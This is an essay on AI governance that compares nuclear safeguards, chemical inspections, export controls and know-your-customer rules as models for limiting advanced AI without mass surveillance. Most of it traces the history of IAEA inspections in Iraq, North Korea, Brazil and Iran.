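# Nuclear, chemical, export and banking controls as precedents for limiting advanced AI without mass surveillance

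## The choice between uncontrolled spread and surveillance

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means, roughly, the most capable AI systems that exist or could soon be built. Many researchers, officials and company heads want to limit who may develop such systems, how powerful they may become and who may use them. If powerful AI spreads freely, somebody may use it for a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, or a developer may lose control of a system and be unable to shut it down. But if nobody checks whether people obey the limits, they restrain only those who would have behaved well anyway, so stopping a technology everywhere requires monitoring everywhere.

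Some people who accept the need for limits on advanced AI fear that the monitoring would do as much harm as the AI. Officials already monitor other dangerous or easily abused activities, some very closely. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium, chemical weapons inspectors visit factories, governments license the export of goods with military uses, and banks must find out who their customers are. The history of these four regimes is evidence of how much monitoring a limit needs and how far the law can restrain the people who do it.

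August (2026) reports in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates called in July 2026 for a global slowdown in AI development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies then asked the US government to build a mechanism for a possible future pause. August, who audits AI systems for a living, expects no pause, because no company or country can risk stopping first. She wants governments to require developers to register their most capable models before release, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit independent auditors to their test environments. These measures would not slow development, but they would give outsiders access to the laboratories, so even oversight without a pause needs rules about who may look at what.

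### Suleyman's dilemma and Bostrom's hypothesis

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and now the head of Microsoft AI, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. The book defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down technologies. Without it, Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) to become cheap enough for many people to cause a catastrophe. They also expect some states to respond to that prospect with "huge levels of surveillance along with massive intrusions into our private lives", which could lead to a dystopia. They see a "narrow path" between these outcomes, which shrinks as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful. They reject giving up the technology too, because they think stagnant societies are prone to collapse.

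The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached the same problem four years earlier in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests clash, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. If a black ball put such destruction within the reach of individuals, he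 argues, states would need preventive policing, with enough surveillance to intercept anyone who began to prepare the act.

Suleyman and Bhaskar treat mass surveillance as a second disaster that would follow a first, because a cataclysm would bring calls for an extreme surveillance system to prevent the next one. Bostrom argues that the system might have to exist beforehand, because the time between a dangerous discovery and its misuse could be hours or days. He grants that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that even a system on standby would bring some risk of totalitarianism. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and he told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

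In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer (2022) rejects surveillance, objecting that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not simply continue. The first objection seems weaker to me.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or some 8,000 people worldwide, would belong to the group that no punishment deters. Halving the group, he adds, might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because very few people would be needed to cause disaster with a sufficiently destructive technology. Brewer's second objection is more fundamental, because the hypothesis holds only if technological development continues. Bostrom rules out a general end to technological research, but he allows that it can make sense to forgo particularly dangerous directions. A limit on the most advanced AI would be such a restriction, and checking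 compliance might require far less surveillance than policing a finished technology that everybody has.

How much surveillance is needed to prevent a dangerous act depends on what the act requires. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments there would have to search homes, because every home would hold the ingredients. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, so governments can watch the material and mostly leave the population alone. Bostrom accepts that restricting access to materials and equipment works well against threats that depend on something scarce. For biotechnology he suggests closer tracking of key equipment, background checks in some laboratories and tighter know-your-customer rules for suppliers, though he warns that such measures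 cover only some scenarios and may work only for a while.

### What there is to watch in AI

AI too has a scarce ingredient, at least at one stage, in compute, the processing power that trains or runs a model. In a training run, a developer passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished numbers, called the model weights, can run the model. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

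*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the best place for governments to intervene. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but AI chips are physical objects, and a few companies dominate key steps in making them. A large training run needs thousands of these chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Officials can therefore find the chips, count them and deny them to a buyer.

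A compute threshold turns this into law by attaching a duty to any training run above a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) estimates that a 10^26 FLOP run would occupy around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the most advanced, for 90 days. Few organisations could do that, and any that did would need a data centre.

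Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it as a first filter, arguing that it rises with capability and risk, that regulators can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The paper also calls it an imperfect proxy and recommends that regulators use it to pick out models for closer examination, then base precautions on what they find.

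A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three each year on the most demanding benchmarks. If that rate held for four years, a capability that once took 60,000 chips running for 90 days would take about 750 of the same chips for the same time. An unchanged threshold would then miss models with capabilities it once covered. If legislators lower it to keep up, the rule reaches many more organisations and becomes harder each year to describe as a check on a few facilities. Sastry and colleagues want governments to exclude small-scale computing from controls entirely to protect privacy, but they concede that some narrow models could be dangerous without much compute.

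Nobody has settled how much an inspector must see, even at large sites. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists unanswered questions, including whether anyone can detect large training runs while preserving the developer's privacy, and whether patterns of processor use can reliably distinguish training from other work.

Compute is less of a constraint once a model has been trained. Running the model, called inference, takes far less compute per user than training did, and a developer who publishes the weights cannot take them back. A government that wanted to control use as well as training would have to look at what people ask their models to do. *Beyond Training* lists privacy and political feasibility at the level of individual queries among the main obstacles to governing inference.

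### Five questions about intrusiveness

The intrusiveness of a regime is how much its watchers see, of whom, how often and with what power to insist. It is always intrusiveness towards some particular group. A nuclear inspection may be very intrusive for the operators of a plant and make no difference at all to the people who live next to it. Five questions bring this out for any regime:

1. Who are the watched? They may be a few sites, an industry, or everyone who opens an account.
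2. What do the watchers see? A yearly total reveals much less than a camera feed or the text of a message.
3. Who are the watchers? International inspectors, government officials and private firms have different powers and different reasons to look.
4. What limits them? Limits include warrants, secrecy rules, the right to cover equipment, and courts that will hear a complaint.
5. What happens on refusal? The answer may be a fine, a prison sentence, a diplomatic protest or nothing.

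Much of the evidence on the fourth question is American and concerns the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable government searches and seizures of their persons, homes, papers and belongings. Officials generally need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, before they search, although the courts allow exceptions.

Bostrom illustrates total surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software classifies the wearer's movements as they happen, and when something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer who can question the wearer or send the police. As safeguards, software blurs intimate body parts, the system can withhold names and faces until they are needed for an investigation, and overseers monitor the officers. But people may remove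 the tag only where other sensors replace it, and a wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output.

The answers to the first two questions are nearly the opposite for a duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The duty covers a few companies, and officials see the total compute and whatever else the law requires. Both the Panopticon and the reporting duty are surveillance in the loose sense, so the word alone gives little information about who is watched or what the watchers see.

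The largest difference between these controls is whether they monitor a few facilities or a whole population. People who run a dangerous facility chose the business, and they usually know that inspectors are coming and can hire lawyers. People monitored as part of a whole population did not choose to be suspects, and most of them will never do anything the monitors care about. Facility inspections can still go deep enough to expose trade or military secrets. Even shallow checks on a whole population can build up a file on everyone.

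### Four precedents of unequal closeness

Discussions of limits on AI often draw on the same four regimes. Suleyman and Bhaskar point to nuclear non-proliferation and moratoriums on chemical weapons as partial successes of containment. They also favour export controls on advanced chips to gain time, and want AI companies to check their customers as parts of the banking industry do. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium. The regimes also differ usefully in who watches and who is watched.

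| Regime | The watchers | The watched | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | International inspectors | States and their nuclear facilities | Large clusters of AI chips |
| Chemical weapons inspections | International inspectors | Weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants | AI companies with trade secrets to protect |
| Dual-use export controls | Government licensing offices | Exporters and their foreign buyers | AI chips, and perhaps model weights |
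| Know-your-customer rules | Banks, on the government's orders | Account holders | Customers of cloud and AI services |

None of the four regimes matches AI closely in every respect. Nuclear safeguards are the closest match on physical scarcity, but a thief can copy model weights and send them electronically, which is impossible with plutonium. Chemical inspectors work inside ordinary private industry, as AI inspectors would, but their treaty bans a kind of weapon that most states had little wish to keep, whereas governments and companies badly want advanced AI. Export controls are only partly an analogy, because the United States already applies them to AI chips. An older dispute over these controls concerned computer code, which resembles model weights more than any machine does. Banking rules are the closest match for the problem of monitoring users, and the only one of the four regimes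 that reaches most adults in rich countries.

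## How nuclear safeguards work, and what Iraq and North Korea changed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957, uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. At first, safeguards covered only the reactors or materials that a state had agreed to submit. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA told its General Conference that the focus had moved from separate facilities to a state's full fuel cycle, which runs from refined uranium to spent reactor fuel.

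### From the declaration to the inspection

The template for these comprehensive safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The state begins by declaring its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. It sets up a national accounting system and sends an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also provides design information for each facility, including its capacity, its layout and how material moves through it. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the design. Mines and ore-processing plants fall outside the system, because full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction,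 from its natural level of under 1 per cent.

The IAEA divides each plant into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure whatever enters and leaves. Operators record every batch and keep the records for at least five years, and the state reports each month's changes within 30 days. The IAEA and the state also agree on a list of strategic points in each plant, such as the exit from a storage vault. On a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to those points and to the records. They compare the operator's records with the state's reports, make their own measurements, take samples, test the operator's instruments and check cameras and seals. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with the most sensitive material and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some of these visits at random without notice.

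The agreement caps routine inspection in inspector-days, each of which is one inspector on site for up to eight hours. Each reactor adds 50 inspector-days to the state's yearly maximum. A plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, adds 30 × √E, where E is its stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, in kilograms weighted by usefulness for weapons. For 8,000 kilograms of plutonium the formula gives about 2,680 inspector-days, enough to keep seven inspectors there every day of the year. Because of the square root, a plant with four times the plutonium adds only twice as many inspector-days. A site with five weighted kilograms or fewer gets at most one routine inspection a year.

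If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it may ask for a special inspection, which can go beyond the strategic points if the state agrees. If the state refuses, the dispute goes to the 35-member Board of Governors, which can call on the state to act without delay. If the IAEA still cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, the Board can report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

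### Why accounting needs cameras and seals

The agreement sets the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA has set numbers for both "timely" and "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is how soon the IAEA aims to detect that such an amount is missing, and it is based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

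| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA (2025) cited the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium in a July 2025 letter to Iran. Critics think the quantities themselves are too large. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kilograms could hypothetically be enough for a bomb.

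Accounting looks for missing material with one subtraction:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and counts 530 at the end. The formula gives 20 kilograms unaccounted for, or two and a half significant quantities. This does not prove theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and every weighing and chemical analysis has some error.

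Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If measurements at a plant of that size are uncertain by 1 per cent of throughput, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A gap of 20 kilograms between the recorded and measured plutonium would then be well within ordinary error, and a gap of zero could hide the loss of enough for several bombs. If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, a test that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without a diversion could catch 95 per cent of diversions only if they were at least about 260 kilograms, or 3.3 standard deviations.

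Striking the balance more often helps, up to a point. A monthly balance at the same plant covers about 670 kilograms, so a 1 per cent uncertainty is under 7 kilograms, less than one significant quantity. Under the 95 per cent standard, a diversion of up to about 22 kilograms could still go undetected. If an instrument reads slightly low every month, its errors also add up instead of cancelling out. And if the IAEA accepts false alarms 5 per cent of the time, a plant with monthly balances and no diversion would have one about every 20 months.

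This is why the agreement supplements accounting with containment and surveillance. An inspector who has measured a container can put a seal on it, and an unbroken seal at the next visit shows that nobody has opened it. A camera above a pool of spent fuel shows whether a heavy transport cask has come or gone. Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it, though they may have to count again if a camera fails.

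Reactors are much easier to safeguard than reprocessing plants because their fuel arrives and leaves as whole assemblies that an inspector can count. Cameras are aimed at places where material could move, though they also film workers. The method works only for material that has been declared.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel, and they found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council passed Resolution 687, which gave the IAEA and a special UN commission the power to search for weapons programmes and dismantle them. Their inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, mostly with electromagnetic separators but also with centrifuges. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings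 that routine inspectors had no right to enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

The accounting had worked as designed, but it did not cover most of Iraq's programme, which was built outside the safeguarded facilities. Iraq began a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel for a single bomb only after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the war stopped that plan. When it had more time, Iraq had chosen the undeclared route, and the IAEA was hardly looking for undeclared sites. The agency had the legal right to ask for special inspections but had never used it to search for such a site.

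Iraq obstructed these inspectors even though they had far greater powers than ordinary safeguards inspectors and, unlike them, the backing of the Security Council and a victorious army. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying the separators away. In September Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents about the weapons programme.

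In early 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places, and that it could rely on information from member states, including their intelligence services, when it did so. A system that monitors only nuclear sites therefore came to depend partly on spying by its members, and the limits in the safeguards agreement do not apply to that spying.

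### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory there and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

The samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. Plutonium can be dated because one of its forms, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. North Korea's samples pointed to several separations over several years. The composition of the waste also did not match that of the declared plutonium, which suggested that more plutonium existed. American satellite photographs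 showed two sites that looked like disguised waste stores, where further samples might have settled how much plutonium North Korea had made.

In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work, and in March it announced it was leaving the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council in April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods that could have revealed the reactor's history. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plants in return for fuel oil and two promised power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze, but they never visited the waste sites. North Korea left the treaty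 in 2003.

Detection worked in North Korea. Inspectors with a few cloth wipes showed within months that the country's declaration was false, and they had specific grounds for asking to see two sites. A better measuring technique could not have got them into those sites. The IAEA can refer a case to the Security Council, but any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto action there, and a government willing to accept the diplomatic consequences can keep inspectors out. More intrusive rules would help most against a state that wants to stay in the treaty while cheating.

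### The Additional Protocol

In 1993, after Iraq, the IAEA began to work out how to look for undeclared activity as well as check declared material. It could take some measures under existing agreements, but others, according to the IAEA, needed new legal authority. Its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state with a safeguards agreement may choose to add the protocol to it.

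The first change is that a signatory declares much more. Its declaration covers mines, every building on a nuclear site, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment, the kind of trade that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network relied on. It also includes the state's general plans for its fuel cycle over the next ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2017). A company that makes centrifuge parts, or a university that studies reprocessing, can now appear in a declaration without ever having handled uranium.

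The protocol also provides for complementary access, meaning visits outside the routine inspection scheme. On 24 hours' notice, inspectors may go to a declared location or, in the protocol's words, "any location specified by the Agency". If they are already at a nuclear site, two hours' notice can be enough to visit another building there. The IAEA may not use this power mechanically or systematically. Outside nuclear sites, it generally needs a question or inconsistency to resolve, and it must normally give the state a chance to explain first.

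Under the protocol, inspectors at a place the state never declared must start with environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results leave the question open. If the state cannot admit them, it must try to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by other means.

In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with a clean cloth, and a laboratory examines the microscopic particles it collects. The isotopes in a single particle can show whether the uranium has passed through an enrichment plant and how far it was enriched. Particles settle on floors and clothing and are hard to remove completely, so a sample can reveal work that stopped long before the inspector arrived. The sample reveals very little else. It does not show who a company's customers are or how a machine is designed. Few techniques in any of the regimes detect so much while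 exposing so little, and this one is possible because enrichment and reprocessing leave physical traces.

Managed access lets the host limit what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help somebody build a weapon. The host may cover equipment, restrict the route or switch off displays, but inspectors must still be able to establish credibly that no undeclared material or activity is present. In a hall full of covered machines, inspectors might be allowed to take wipes and radiation readings, then ask to see one machine, chosen at random, uncovered. They can often find out what they need to know about uranium without learning how the machines work.

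### How much inspecting the IAEA does

Inspectors use the wider powers sparingly. In 2018 they made 183 complementary access visits, about 6 per cent of the 3,011 verification activities in the field, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The power also works because inspectors might visit any site.

More information can reduce the number of visits. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how its staff now work out every plausible route a state could take to get material for a bomb, and how long each would take. They sort the routes into those needing two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more, and put more effort into the short routes and the most sensitive materials. When they revised this method and applied it to 45 states, the expected number of field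 visits a year stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. Analysts in Vienna do some of the checking by studying satellite images and published information.

IAEA safeguards are a small operation. In 2025 the agency applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to a summary of its annual statement in an Egyptian news report, Sada El-Balad's *The Atomic Agency Reveals the World's Nuclear Account*. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds that the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, told Nuclear Engineering International that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar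 days in the field in 2023. There were a little over 1,300 locations that year, so each received about 11 days on average. The regular budget for verification has recently been around €150 million a year. The IAEA also receives voluntary contributions, and it calls such outside support "not optional".

The assurances this money buys vary in strength from state to state. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2025, 138 also had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these. For the other 63, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material. It drew the same limited conclusion for 32 states without the protocol. Another 11, with little or no nuclear activity, still used an old form of agreement that suspended most checks, and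 the IAEA drew no conclusion about them. Nearly thirty years after the Board approved the protocol to remedy the failure in Iraq, the IAEA could rule out hidden material in about two-fifths of the states required to declare all their nuclear material.

### Protections for the inspected, and resistance

Much of the 1972 text protects the people and companies under inspection. The IAEA must ask for the minimum information it needs and guard commercial and industrial secrets. It may not share what it learns with any state, organisation or person, except for specific information that it may give to its Board and to staff who need it. If a state considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises without taking them away. A state can also request a separate balance area around a secret process step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes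 out without seeing the step itself. Inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff, and the state may send officials to accompany them.

A state may also refuse an individual inspector without giving a reason. The IAEA must then propose somebody else, and only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the Board. The veto protects states against spies, since inspectors are nationals of other countries, but a government can also use it to remove an inspector who knows its plants too well. The Additional Protocol weakened the veto slightly by treating a state that does not object within three months as having accepted the inspector.

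The United States has a wider protection in its own version of the protocol, which took effect in 2009. It may exclude any activity of direct national security significance, along with the associated places and information, and it decides what qualifies. A state bound not to have nuclear weapons could never have this exception, because inspectors could not then tell a secret base from a secret bomb plant. The American exception weakens safeguards little, since the country is already known to have nuclear weapons. American law also protects private owners by requiring the government to give written notice to the owner, operator or occupant of a place before complementary access, under the provision that CounselStack reproduces.

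In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant and would not let inspectors see them. Brazil said it was protecting its own technology, while some foreign analysts suspected it wanted to hide where the design had come from. Under a compromise, inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the machines and measure the uranium going in and coming out. They could still account for the declared uranium, but they were less able to judge how much the machines could produce, and so whether the plant could be enriching more uranium than Brazil declared.

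Brazil has also refused the Additional Protocol. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials also point out that Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since 1991. The refusal matters more than most because Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a submarine reactor. INFCIRC/153 lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, if it first arranges with the IAEA how long the material will stay out and what the state will report.

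The complaint behind Brazil's position predates the treaty. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Community objected that inspecting only countries without the bomb would burden their industries but not American and Soviet ones, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The United States offered to open its civilian plants to inspection voluntarily, but it signed the agreement only in 1977 and brought it into force in 1980. The other four nuclear-weapon states later made their own offers. Under these agreements, the state chooses which facilities are eligible, the IAEA selects among them, and the state may withdraw material. For 2025, the IAEA could say only that the material under safeguards at the selected facilities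 in these five countries had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow, Sada El-Balad reports.

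## Nuclear inspections in Iran from the 2015 agreement to the loss of access

In 2015 Iran accepted monitoring that went well beyond the Additional Protocol, but by the end of 2026 the IAEA could visit only one Iranian power station. The monitoring was part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), under which Iran limited its nuclear work and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union lifted sanctions on its oil, banks and shipping. For 15 years Iran would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, and for ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. Ernest Moniz (2015), then the US Energy Secretary and one of the deal's negotiators, estimated in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make material for a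 first bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

### What the agreement added to ordinary safeguards

Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified, and accepted further measures lasting 10 to 25 years. At the Natanz enrichment plant, the IAEA could install monitors that measured enrichment continuously. Each monitor sits on a pipe, counts the gamma rays from uranium-235 in the gas and combines the count with the gas pressure and temperature. With older methods, inspectors took samples and waited for a laboratory to analyze them. Electronic seals transmitted their status, and inspectors could enter the relevant buildings at Natanz daily on request.

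Other measures covered the supply of centrifuges and uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas inside a thin rotor tube, and some models join several tubes with flexible parts called bellows. Iran would give the IAEA an inventory of every tube and bellows, and for 20 years inspectors could count and number them and keep cameras on the equipment that made them. For 25 years the IAEA could also follow uranium ore concentrate, the product of mines and mills, to the conversion plant at Isfahan. Full safeguards do not cover this stage.

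These measures reduced the need to search the rest of the country. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium. If inspectors could account for all of Iran's centrifuges and uranium, Iran could not equip a secret plant without also hiding a mine, a conversion plant and a centrifuge workshop. Most Iranians were under no additional surveillance. The cost was also low. IAEA (2020) estimated it at €9.2 million a year, including the Additional Protocol, which is about 6 per cent of the agency's regular verification budget.

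### The 24-day clock

Cameras and counters work only at known sites. For suspected undeclared sites, the agreement set a timetable for settling disputes over access:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| None | The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about a place and asks for an explanation. |
| Day 0 | If the explanation does not settle the matter, the IAEA requests access in writing and gives its reasons. |
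| Day 14 | Iran and the IAEA must have agreed on access or on another way to answer the question. |
| Day 21 | If they have not, a Joint Commission of the eight parties advises on what Iran must do, by consensus or with at least five votes. |
| Day 24 | Iran must carry it out. |

The four Western governments and the European Union had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a decision. If Iran still refused, a party could take the complaint to the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Diplomats called this "snapback", and it was designed to prevent the kind of veto that can protect a state like North Korea.

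Moniz emphasised to the senators that the 24-day limit did not replace the Additional Protocol's 24-hour notice. The protocol sets no deadline for resolving a refusal, so the limit capped the delay. In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, David Albright (2015), a former inspector in Iraq who took no position on the agreement as a whole, welcomed the new consequences for refusal but thought access would come too late. He understood the 24 days to be a compromise between Iran's demand for three months and the other side's wish for a few days at most. Senator Bob Corker objected that Iran would get even longer, because the IAEA had to explain its suspicions before the 24 days began.

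### Could Iran have removed the evidence in time?

Both sides of the argument cited the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested centrifuges. The agency asked to inspect it in February 2003. Iran delayed for six months and renovated the building, but environmental samples still revealed nuclear work. Moniz took this as proof that 24 days would not be enough to clean up. But Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, pointed out in The New York Times' *Provision in Iran Accord Is Challenged by Some Nuclear Experts* (2015) that the renovated rooms had shown no trace of enrichment, and that inspectors had found uranium only in parts that Iran had left alone. According to Albright, Iran had forgotten to replace a ventilation duct and was unlikely to repeat the mistake.

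Iran cleaned up more thoroughly at Lavizan-Shian, a site with alleged links to military nuclear work. It demolished the buildings and scraped away the earth, and the IAEA found no nuclear material there. The cleanup took many months, though, and a demolition is visible in satellite images.

Albright thought the answer depended on scale. He judged that in 24 days Iran could probably hide tests of high explosives, a small centrifuge workshop, or an enrichment plant with up to a few hundred advanced machines if it had designed the building so the machines could be removed quickly. Iran would struggle to hide thousands of centrifuges, a reactor, or explosive tests that used natural uranium. Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator, similarly told The New York Times that the more significant the secret activity, the harder it would be to remove the evidence.

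Moniz had some experimental support. He told Politico (*Moniz*, 2015) that his department had tried and failed to clean up after work with very small quantities of uranium. Kelley (2016), in *Signatures in the production of Highly Enriched Uranium*, reached a similar view by examining how a bomb-maker turns enriched uranium gas into metal, a process that leaves traces at many steps. The evidence therefore mostly favours Moniz on work with uranium. Albright's objection is strongest for work without it, such as tests of ordinary explosives. These leave no uranium for a cloth wipe to pick up, so inspectors would have to arrive while the equipment was still there.

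On 26 and 27 January 2020, the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared places under the Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2020). Iran refused for seven months and gave way in August, after the agency's Board had passed a resolution. Samples from both places still contained processed uranium, although the suspected work dated from before 2004. The 24-day procedure had not shortened the delay. The United States had left the agreement by then, so the remaining Western members had only four of the five votes they needed to overrule Iran.

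### How access shrank between 2018 and 2025

In January 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. According to Lawfare, the documents covered undeclared work on explosives and detonators, and the operation eventually led inspectors to another warehouse, at Turquzabad, where they found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The work described in the archive was part of a weapons effort that Iran had mostly stopped in 2003, and the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the 2015 limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions.

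Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages, mostly announcing each step. The IAEA reported that by September 2020 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than ten times the permitted size. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the agreement's extra monitoring. It left cameras running but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions, which it never did. In June 2022, as the Board was criticising it over the unexplained uranium, Iran removed 27 cameras. In 2023 it excluded several of the most experienced inspectors, using its right to refuse individual inspectors.

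The IAEA therefore lost the monitoring added in 2015 years before it lost ordinary safeguards. Without cameras in the workshops, it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made, and reinstalling cameras later could not recover the missing record. Ford (2025) notes that by 2024 the agency could only estimate Iran's total stock of enriched uranium, at more than 6,200 kilograms. About 142 kilograms of that was at 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Most of the work of enrichment comes early, and Moniz had told the senators that even uranium at 20 per cent was about nine-tenths of the way to bomb material.

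Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants regularly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, they would have detected Iran enriching uranium to weapons grade or diverting it to a secret site. But Iran was by then able to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within days, so other governments would have had little time to respond.

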